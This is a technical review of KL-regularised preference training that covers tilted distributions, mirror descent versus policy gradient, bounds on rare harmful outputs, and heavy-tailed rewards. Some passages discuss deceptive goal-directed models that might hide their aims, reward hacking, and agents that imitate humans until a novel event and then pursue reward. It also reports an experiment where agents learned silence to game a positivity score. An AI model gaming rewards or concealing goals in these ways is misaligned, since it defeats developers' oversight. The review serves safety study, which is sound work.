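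Training can also minimise the KL divergence in the opposite order, KL(π*‖π). Fan shows how to do this by sampling from the reference model, weighting each sample by exp(r/β) and training the policy to imitate the weighted samples. Both orders have the same optimum if the model can represent π* exactly, so the choice matters when it cannot or when training ends early. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, weighted imitation performed about as well as standard methods. Korbak cites a 2023 comparison in which the two orders traded off alignment and diversity differently, and lists the biases of such algorithms as an open problem.

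Fan also says that the equivalence concerns the target distribution, and that he does not claim practical algorithms reach it. Stopping a run early adds another gap between the trained policy and that target, and the Bayesian account has no standard reason for stopping at one step rather than another.

Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. Korbak and colleagues mention this pattern, but their account does not explain it. The formula for π* produces it in a simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the tilt raises the average reward by s²/β and produces a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats, so the gain is s√(2 KL). With s = 1, a divergence of 2 nats brings 2 points of reward, and 8 nats bring 4. However, this relates the optima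 for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed policies during training. It would explain their result only if a policy partway through training resembled the optimum for some larger β.

### Preference training as conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask whether the Bayesian reading describes how a trained model works, as well as the distribution it is trained towards. They think of a pretrained language model as a predictor that infers what kind of world would have produced the text so far and continues accordingly. A prompt conditions the predictor on particular words, and a reward can condition it less directly, for example on "this text satisfies the following criteria". Their *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, which they call "plausible, but uncertain", is that preference training produces a predictor conditioned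 in some such way rather than an agent that pursues high reward.

The difference matters to them because they hope to make a predictor safe by choosing a safe condition. If training has instead produced an agent with its own objective, there is no reason to expect the agent to drop that objective when the condition changes, and it might hide what it was doing.

They describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. First, a predictor of helpful people must contain some machinery for modelling how people pursue goals, and training might remove the rest of the predictor and leave that machinery choosing the model's outputs directly. Second, the condition could be so complicated that a simple goal-directed system is easier for training to find. With a prompt, the developer supplies the condition as text, but preference training has to store it in the model's weights.

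Hubinger and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a possible safeguard. They write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues held in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. They do not believe the formal result covers early stopping, though they suspect the practical difference may be small. They also note that fine-tuned models often lose variety in a way the Bayesian limit does not predict, which suggests there may be other, more worrying departures from that limit.

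Even if the hypothesis is true, developers may not know which condition they have imposed. A reward of 1 for a picture with a cat in it and 0 otherwise has an obvious meaning. A reward for helpfulness could correspond to "this is a very helpful AI", or equally to "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues propose asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using its logarithm as the reward. Failing that, they recommend bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update. But the update can still be large when β is small, because even a one-point lead in reward can then outweigh a very low reference probability.

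In his thesis, Korbak separates the mathematical result, which treats the optimum as a conditional distribution, from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. The result would not establish this claim even if training reached the optimum on every training prompt, because a predictor and a reward-seeking agent could give the same responses with the same probabilities on all of those prompts and then behave differently on a new one. The stronger claim is about the process that produces the output, and the posterior specifies only what the output should be, so evidence for the claim would have to come from how models generalise or from their internal workings.

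## When stopping early gives the same policy as a KL penalty

Under one idealised kind of training without a KL penalty, the policy passes through the tilted distributions in order, from large β to small, so choosing when to stop amounts to choosing β. It does so even though the objective is only to maximise the learned reward and does not single out any tilted distribution. The policy-gradient methods that most developers use follow a different path, which differs most in how it treats rare responses.

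### The exact case

Suppose that the rewards are fixed, each response has its own adjustable parameter, and the developer can compute averages over all responses exactly. Mirror descent, which in this setting is the same as the natural-gradient method, chooses each new policy by solving a small penalised problem:

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximises E[r(y)] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The penalty is for leaving the current policy π_t, not the reference model, and η is the step size. This is the problem behind the tilted distribution, with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β, so it has the same solution:

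π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η r(y)) / Z_t.

Training starts from π_ref, and every step multiplies each response's probability by another factor of exp(η r(y)). The constants Z_t are the same for all responses, so after t steps

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(ηt r(y)).

That is the tilted distribution with β = 1/(ηt). If the step size varies, β is one divided by the sum of the steps.

With η = 0.1, the earlier table for three responses also describes a single run, which matches the policy for β = 1 after 10 steps, β = 0.5 after 20 and β = 0.25 after 40. A developer who stops when the KL divergence reaches a limit also gets the highest expected reward possible within that limit. The tilted distribution maximises the penalised objective, so no other policy can have a higher expected reward without more divergence.

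Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove the equivalence in continuous time, including for tasks with many steps and random outcomes. When the task is a single response, natural-gradient training raises log π(y) at the rate r(y) − r̄, where r̄ is the policy's average reward. By time t, log π(y) − log π_ref(y) therefore equals t r(y) minus an amount common to all responses. The policy that maximises E[r] − (1/t) KL(π‖π_ref) satisfies the same equation. Müller and Cayci also show that training that never stops converges to the reward-maximising policy closest to π_ref in KL divergence.

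In the exact case, every policy reached during training is the optimum for some β, which also provides the missing step in explaining the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues saw.

Developers often use a penalty and stop early as well. In the exact case with small steps, the policy is then still a tilted distribution, but with an effective coefficient of

β / (1 − exp(−βηt)).

With ηt = 10, the effective coefficient is 0.16 for β = 0.1, 0.1005 for β = 0.001, and 0.1 with no penalty. A small penalty therefore has almost no effect when ηt is much smaller than 1/β, and β alone does not determine the policy that training produces.

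### Why ordinary policy gradients take another path

Give each response a parameter θ_y, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). Mirror descent raises θ_y by η r(y). Ordinary policy gradient, on which PPO and GRPO build, changes it in proportion to

π(y) [r(y) − r̄].

The extra factor π(y), which Sinha and colleagues identified as a cause of collapse, is there because training learns from the policy's own samples.

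Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.01 under the reference model, and a wrong answer with probability 0.89. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. On the mirror-descent path, the probabilities of A and B are multiplied by the same factor at every step, so A stays ten times as probable as B. Under policy gradient, the initial gradient is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for A's logit and 0.0089 for B's, so the ratio of A's probability to B's starts to grow at once.

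With small steps, the whole path can be solved exactly. The quantities exp(−θ_A) and exp(−θ_B) fall at the same rate because the factor π(y) cancels, so their difference stays constant. If the initial parameters are the logs of the probabilities, the two quantities start at 10 and 100, and their difference is 90. As θ_A grows, exp(−θ_A) approaches zero and exp(−θ_B) approaches 90. B's weight before normalisation, exp(θ_B), therefore never exceeds 1/90, while A's grows without limit.

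| Total correct | A, mirror descent | B, mirror descent | A, policy gradient | B, policy gradient | A-to-B ratio, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (start) | 10.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 10 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 48.2% | 1.8% | 26 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2% | 88.9% | 1.1% | 77 |
| 99% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 98.6% | 0.4% | 254 |

B's probability rises at first, then falls, even though B is correct. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for an idealised version of GRPO: the correct answer with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability, unless there is a tie at the start. The probability on wrong answers spreads evenly among them as it shrinks to zero. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the speed of training on a prompt but not the path.

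Rad and colleagues label the mirror-descent path "GRPO with KL regularization". Their derivation penalizes moving away from the current policy, as in the exact case above. The more familiar penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model does not turn policy gradient into mirror descent.

The two paths are hard to tell apart by KL divergence. At 90% correct, the mirror-descent policy is 1.67 nats from the reference model and the policy-gradient policy is 1.72, although B is seven times rarer under the policy-gradient policy. Some experiments on overoptimisation have found that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, but a match in reward and KL divergence would not show that the policies were alike.

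### A vanishing penalty and no penalty at all

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that a tiny penalty can give a different result from no penalty. They model a policy that first picks a reasoning strategy and then writes an answer. They prove that, for any fixed β above zero, policy-gradient training converges to a tilted distribution on the training prompts. If β then shrinks towards zero, the limit keeps the reference model's ratios among the valid strategies. Without a penalty, the policy collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. In the two-answer example, the limits are 91% and 9% with a vanishing penalty, and 100% and 0% without one.

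The first limit assumes that each run has time to converge, but a weak penalty takes a long time to pull the ratio back. When the policy-gradient run in the table reaches 99% correct, the reward is still widening the gap between A and B about a hundred times faster than a penalty with β = 0.001 would narrow it. A run that stops there ends with a policy close to the one it would have reached without the penalty.

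Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a more severe result in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They construct a prompt for which the reference model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. Even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, policy gradient can make that response exponentially rare while the average reward rises steadily. Training then stalls because the best response is too rare to affect the gradient, and recovery takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty does not prevent this. For the policy to come within ε of the maximum reward, the penalty's coefficient β must be of order ε or smaller, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy strongly back toward the reference model only after the best response has become rare.

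This cannot happen on the mirror-descent path, because the best response always scores at least the average, so its probability never falls. A developer who stopped a policy-gradient run during the stall would have a policy with a higher average reward than the reference model but a much lower chance of giving the best response, which is not true of any tilted distribution.

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues analyse periodically resetting the reference model to the latest policy. Each stretch of training between resets can then use a strong penalty, which makes its small problem easy to solve, and together the stretches approximate mirror descent. Solving k stretches exactly, each with penalty β, gives the same tilted distribution as solving one stretch from the original reference with penalty β/k.

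Real runs depend on more than that formal target. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on a summarisation task and found that runs with resets reached a similar learned reward but a significantly higher true reward. They think resets steer training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy alter the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

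### Clipping, sampling noise and shared weights

PPO and GRPO clip their updates, which limits how much the policy can gain from changing a response's probability on a single batch. Rad and colleagues calculate that with small steps, clipping doesn't affect the average direction of training to first order, so it doesn't make these methods behave like mirror descent in that case. The calculation doesn't settle what happens when steps are large enough for clipping to occur often.

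Sampling noise makes the loss of variety worse. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) tracks the ratios between the probabilities of three correct tokens during a GRPO run. The ratios grew steadily while their total probability stayed high, and a token that became too rare to be sampled did not come back.

In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) ask why trained models lose variety among correct answers that the tilted distribution would keep. They simulated a policy over 300 responses, including two groups of correct ones. When the two groups started with equal probability, training with unlimited samples kept them equal. With 8, 16 or 32 samples per step, their probabilities diverged, generally faster with fewer samples.

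They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty (β = 0.01 or 0.05), some with unequal group sizes. In 92.4% of the trials, one of the groups fell below one expected sample per step within the first 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those recovered within the next 200 steps. A longer window might have shown more recoveries, but the typical trajectory was still falling toward zero. Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because policy gradient enlarges whatever imbalance the noise creates. On the mirror-descent path, a chance imbalance would persist but would not reinforce itself.

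The effect looks milder in a real model. Li and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, and its average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 20.9% to 24.8% with one attempt and from 44.2% to 45.4% with eight. When they also replayed correct solutions from the original model that training had made less likely, accuracy was 24.9% with one attempt and 46.9% with eight.

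Shared weights also break the exact result, because an update for one prompt changes the responses to others. In the model Cheng and colleagues analyse, each pair of prompts has an overlap, which measures how similar their internal features are. If training multiplies the odds of one strategy over another by 100 on one prompt, it multiplies them by 10 on a prompt with an overlap of 0.5, whether or not the first strategy works there. The policy on the second prompt is then tilted towards rewards earned on other prompts, and no value of β makes it equivalent to a tilt towards the second prompt's own rewards.

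Their experiments are consistent with this but do not test it closely. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and compared its responses before and after training, using 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Part of that drop would also occur on the mirror-descent path, because removing wrong answers removes the strategies that produced them. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 responses, which is consistent with training amplifying strategies too rare to appear in such a small sample.

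### How close on-policy training stays to its starting point

Reinforcement learning without a penalty still tends to stay near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised training on the same prompts. They trained dozens of models with different settings and measured how much each had forgotten, using six unrelated benchmarks for the language models. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept far more of their old abilities.

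The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment that could be run to convergence, and 71% in the language models. The divergence was KL(π_ref‖π). The usual penalty uses the opposite order, KL(π‖π_ref), which explained 93% in the small experiment.

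To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two learned from the policy's own samples and two from fixed data, and one method in each pair also trained against wrong answers. Both methods that used the policy's own samples reached a given accuracy with less divergence than the two that used fixed data, so training against wrong answers was not the cause.

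They also offer a theorem that policy gradient converges to the always-successful policy closest to the starting policy. In the two-answer example, that policy gives A 91% and B 9%, but policy gradient does not converge to it. The proof treats each step as filtering the policy's samples for correct answers and imitating the result perfectly, which would reach the closest policy in one step. A gradient step goes only part of the way, and it moves A further than B. An extension of the theorem allows imitation errors with a finite total, but it cannot hold in general, because filtering preserves the current ratio between correct answers and so later steps never undo an early error.

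The paper warns that neural networks generally violate an assumption of the proof, which may prevent exact convergence. The two-answer example shows that the problem occurs even without neural networks. In the paper's small experiment, a supervised run trained on labels from the closest perfectly accurate policy forgot less than reinforcement learning did, which would be hard to explain if reinforcement learning had already found that policy.

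The experimental finding can hold without the theorem. In the two-answer example, the closest policy that always succeeds is 2.21 nats from the reference model. Policy gradient ends 2.30 nats away and no longer answers B. Supervised training on a teacher who always answers B ends 4.61 nats away. Reinforcement learning stays closer to the reference model than supervised training on an outside teacher does, and it can do so while losing nearly all the variety among correct answers.

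### The update used for Kimi models

The update used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 is much closer to the exact case. It samples from the current policy and fits the log ratio between the new policy and the current one to a target. For an exact mirror-descent step, the target would be η r(y) − log Z_t. Estimating log Z_t from a few samples is unreliable, so the update replaces it with η times the average reward.

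Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that, with unlimited samples and a perfect fit, this substitution gives a new policy that maximises the reward minus two penalties, the KL divergence from the current policy and a chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(y)/π_t(y) − 1)² over the current policy's responses, and it penalises large jumps in probability more heavily. Its weight adjusts automatically, and the steps are most cautious when the average reward is low.

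In the two-answer example, an exact mirror-descent step with η = 10 would raise the success rate from 11% to 99.96%, while the Kimi update raises it to 77%. Both keep A ten times as probable as B, because the change in a response's probability depends only on its reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the Kimi policy is therefore still a tilted distribution, but at β = 0.30 instead of 0.10. The second penalty slows training but keeps the policy on the same path. When rewards take many values, the penalty also changes the path, because it reduces the largest gains the most.

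Xu and colleagues found the update more stable than GRPO on mathematical reasoning. A real run fits the target only approximately and from limited samples, so it has the same problems with noise and shared weights.

### Which claims hold for a stopped run

Some properties of the tilted distribution hold on either path. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the policy. After any finite number of exact steps, every response that the reference model could give is still possible, so the policy's average learned reward is below the maximum if any of those responses scores lower.

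Only mirror descent, or something close to it, preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally good responses. The same condition applies to interpreting a stopped run as a Bayesian posterior, because that interpretation depends on every response being weighted by exp(r/β). Even under mirror descent, one stopping point may correspond to different values of β on different prompts. If a developer divides rewards by their standard deviation, as in GRPO, the policy initially moves 1.7 times as fast on a prompt with a 10% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate.

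When the equivalence fails, rare errors in the reward model can spread more slowly. Under mirror descent, the bad outputs whose learned reward is one point too high reach half of all outputs at ηt = 4.6 if they start at 1%, and at 13.8 if they start at one in a million. Under plain policy gradient, if we treat the bad outputs as one response and everything else as another, the corresponding values of ηt are about 54 and 500,000. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards lowers the second value to about 1,000, but that assumes exact averages, and in a real run the policy learns nothing from an output it never samples.

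Early stopping with policy gradient can therefore protect against rare, overrated outputs far better than the matching KL penalty, but it holds back rare good outputs just as strongly. The protection is weaker when the network shares weights across prompts. If a kind of bad output is common and scores well on one prompt, training can make it more likely on another before the policy has ever produced it there.

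## What theorems say closeness to the reference model guarantees

A small KL divergence means that a policy's common behaviour is still much like its reference model's, as developers often assume. It guarantees much less about rare outputs, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Stronger guarantees hold only if training reaches the exact optimum, if extreme rewards are rare enough, or if the reference model can itself be trusted.

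### Two bounds on a rare output

Suppose the reference model gives some harmful output a probability of p = 10⁻⁶, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. Under the tilted distribution the output has probability p exp(r/β)/Z. The exponential is at most e¹⁰. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and it is at least 1 because no reward is negative. So

π*(y) ≤ e^(1/β) π_ref(y) = e¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.022.

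The bound holds however wrong the learned reward is, as long as the reward stays within its range. In the worst case, where the harmful output scores 1 and every other output scores 0, the harmful output has probability 0.0216, which is close to the bound.

Now suppose we know only that a policy satisfies a KL budget of K nats. Let q be the probability it gives the harmful output. Treating all other responses as a single response can't increase the divergence, so

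q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

Solving for the largest q gives the following limits.

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of the output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 13.8 | 1 |

A policy can reach each of these limits by raising the output's probability to q and scaling down the probabilities of all other outputs in proportion. The limits are high because the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of p. If the output were a thousand times rarer, a KL divergence of 1 nat would still allow it a probability of 0.059, while the bound for the tilted distribution would fall a thousandfold, to 0.000022.

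A budget of 10 nats is a natural comparison for β = 0.1 because the divergence at the optimum is at most 1/β = 10 nats. The penalty there cannot exceed the gain in reward, which is at most 1. A developer who knows only that the divergence is within 10 nats has to allow for a probability as high as 0.76. If the developer also knows that training reached the optimum, the probability is at most 0.022.

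A policy can come close to the optimum of the penalised objective and still produce a harmful output far more often than the reference model does. Its shortfall on that objective is β KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 points, which a developer could easily miss, allows a divergence of 0.1 nats from π*. If all responses have the same reward, π* is the reference model, and a policy with that shortfall can give a harmful output a probability of 1.2% when its reference probability is one in a million, a 12,000-fold increase.

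Real runs seem to miss the optimum by more than this. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Policies trained with PPO and GRPO earned much less reward than this limit. Every tilted distribution attains the highest reward for its divergence, so these policies were not tilted distributions for any β, and the stronger bound does not apply to them. The limit was estimated from samples of the reference model, and n samples per prompt cannot be used to estimate it beyond a divergence of log n nats.

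Sampling N responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit in the same experiments. This method can return an output only if it is among the N samples, so the output's probability is at most N times its reference probability. With N = 64, the divergence is at most 3.17 nats and the harmful output's probability is at most 0.0064%. Another policy with the same divergence could give that output a probability of 27%.

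A KL budget is more useful for limiting changes in averages. By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of K nats limits the change in the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 to at most √(K/2). A budget of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.1, but at 2 nats or more the inequality gives no meaningful limit.

None of these bounds implies that the true reward will improve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, at the exact optimum, the average true reward changes by its covariance, under the reference model, with the weight exp(r/β)/Z. If high-scoring responses tend to be good, the change is positive. But as β falls, a few top-scoring responses dominate the weights, and the change depends on whether those few are good.

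Suppose the three responses with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The average true reward is 0.08 under the reference model. It rises to 0.095 at β = 2, then falls to 0.03 at β = 1 and −0.60 at β = 0.5. Even a perfect optimiser would make this model worse if β were too small. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the results of using the learned and true rewards in proportion to 1/√n, though averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share.

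### When extreme scores are not rare enough

The bound of 0.022 assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but learned rewards often have no fixed limits. Without those limits, the guarantee from a KL budget depends on how quickly the probability of a score falls as the score increases.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure, 2024) shows that if the upper tail of the reward distribution under the reference model falls at least as fast as a normal distribution's, the average reward can rise by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. With exponential tails, the limit can grow in proportion to the divergence itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace such limits with an exact formula for the gain at the optimum, β[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)]. When rewards are normally distributed, this formula agrees exactly with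 square-root scaling, although they say it disproves that scaling.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any positive KL budget, some policy has an average reward above the target and stays within the budget. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of a score above x exceeds e^(−tx) once x is large enough. If the rewards are light-tailed, a fixed KL budget limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does.

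In the proof for heavy tails, the policy gives scores above a high threshold t a total probability of c/t, where c is a constant. This adds roughly c or more to the average reward, because each of those scores is at least t. The KL divergence is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. When the tail is heavy, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises.

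Two simple distributions show the difference. The probability of a score above t is t⁻³ in one and e^(−t) in the other. Each row of the table describes a policy whose average reward is at least about 10 points above the reference model's.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL cost with a t⁻³ tail (nats) | KL cost with an e^(−t) tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
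| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy with the heavy-tailed reward behaves like the reference model in all but one response in 100,000, yet its average learned reward is much higher. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can have improved very little, because the divergence is close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Heavy tails also make Z infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the penalised objective has no maximum.

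They also prove a favourable result. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the two are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is that exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error. If the two are independent, the optimal policy tilts towards the true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. (Strictly, the tails have to be lighter than any exponential. With an e^(−t) tail, Z becomes infinite once β falls to 1.)

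Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. A weaker assumption, that errors average zero at every level of true reward, is not enough. In their counterexample, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Extreme learned rewards then come almost entirely from errors on mediocre responses. As we select for higher learned rewards, the average true reward approaches only 1, the top of that range (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their conclusion still holds).

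To see whether heavy tails occur in practice, they tested two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on Llama's responses looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

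Sampling gives little information about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama gave it a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward and increase its KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats. This is the opposite of catastrophic Goodhart, in which a policy can gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence.

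These reward models are old and small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If they are, the drops in true quality that other researchers have measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is dependence between error and true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why preference fine-tuning works as well as it does.

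They also do not claim that training would find the catastrophic policies, which are one family among many that score well. They think training is more likely to find them when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the average learned reward is large, a policy can raise it further at the same divergence by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting its ordinary responses get worse.

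Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. For an order α above 1 it is

D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E[(π(y)/π_ref(y))^α] / (α − 1), with y drawn from π_ref.

If the order-2 Rényi divergence from the reference model, D₂, is at most 1 nat, an output with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can rise to a probability of at most 0.0013. The limit is 0.095 if the KL divergence is at most 1 nat instead. At 10 nats, the limits are 0.15 for Rényi and 0.76 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, provided their tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition excludes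 power laws such as t⁻³, which fall more slowly. Limiting D₂ still bounds the average reward for a t⁻³ tail, though, because the average is at most e^(D₂/2) times the root mean square of the reference model's rewards, which is finite for that tail.

The tilted distribution keeps every response possible, but the best policy within the Rényi budget gives zero probability to every response that scores below some threshold. That policy could therefore rule out a good response that the reward model underrates.

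Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails by raising the absolute value of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, while with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off. The results were similar when they trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with meaningless tokens, where the scores were heavy-tailed without any transformation. They used the same penalty coefficient throughout, but the Rényi divergence at these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the stability may have come from the penalty's greater strength rather than its form.

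### When the reference model only imitates trusted people

Even a policy that stays very close to its reference model is only as safe as that model. Reference models imperfectly imitate text and demonstrations written by people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to the reference model also stays close to the people that model imitates.

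A policy close to the imitator need not be close to the trusted people, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The divergence KL(trusted‖imitator), which imitation training reduces, is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted people. If the limit on divergence from the imitator is 1 nat, a policy could take the action 22% of the time.

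Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator leaves a gap in unfamiliar situations, so better imitation would not fully solve the problem. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could have produced the observed behaviour, gives each program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

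According to the theorem, after an event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and the target level of reward. It does not depend on how careful the trusted people are or, directly, on how much of their behaviour the imitator has seen.

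The proof pairs every program with a modified copy that behaves identically until the event happens and then follows the reward-seeking policy. If the change adds Δ bits, the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. The two make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. When the event happens, the copies together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the divergence between them is at most Δ log 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

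An agent can imitate people until some simple event happens for the first time, and save its KL budget for afterwards. More training data helps only by leaving fewer such events. Cohen and colleagues prove that this progress is extremely slow, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem does not show that every small KL budget would fail. Ten nats is only about 14 bits, and a program that specifies an event and a reward function would probably need many more. But the budget in the theorem covers the agent's whole lifetime, so an agent that used 10 nats on each of 1,000 successive tasks would have used about 14,400 bits. The safety argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, that the agent is capable enough to find a way to achieve it, and that real language models resemble Solomonoff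 induction in the relevant way.

Other measures of distance can do worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance, for example, adds up differences in probability without considering their ratios. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on this distance, the best policy adds probability only to reward-maximising actions, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

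Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and the agent, which started from the same model, played a teacher. The agent's reward was a separate model's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. They had trouble finding a fixed KL penalty that worked, so they built a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the policy.

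The agents learned to say almost nothing. If the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early in the conversation to establish the silence, after which staying silent added little divergence. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing and the agent was less consistent, but it still used most of its budget to move towards silence.

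With GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, the untrained base model's transcripts won 84.7% of comparisons against the 10-nat agent's and 88.7% against the 20-nat agent's. The 10-nat agent's transcripts won 82.3% of comparisons against the 20-nat agent's.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budgets, which halved the average budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agent and became more frequent for the 20-nat agent. A small divergence per token therefore offers little reassurance in a long conversation, because a policy can switch to a strange pattern once and then continue it with almost no further divergence.

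A budget of 10 nats would let a policy always do something that its reference does in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations, even if the reference were a perfect imitator. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was further from human behaviour than from the model imitating it. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment clearly shows that a moderate budget can permit bad behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that flaws in the imitator were responsible.

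The experiments also used old models, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, which date from 2023. Cohen and colleagues trained only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. They did three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward. A current base model might give less probability to such odd behaviour, but stronger training might be better at finding whatever remained.

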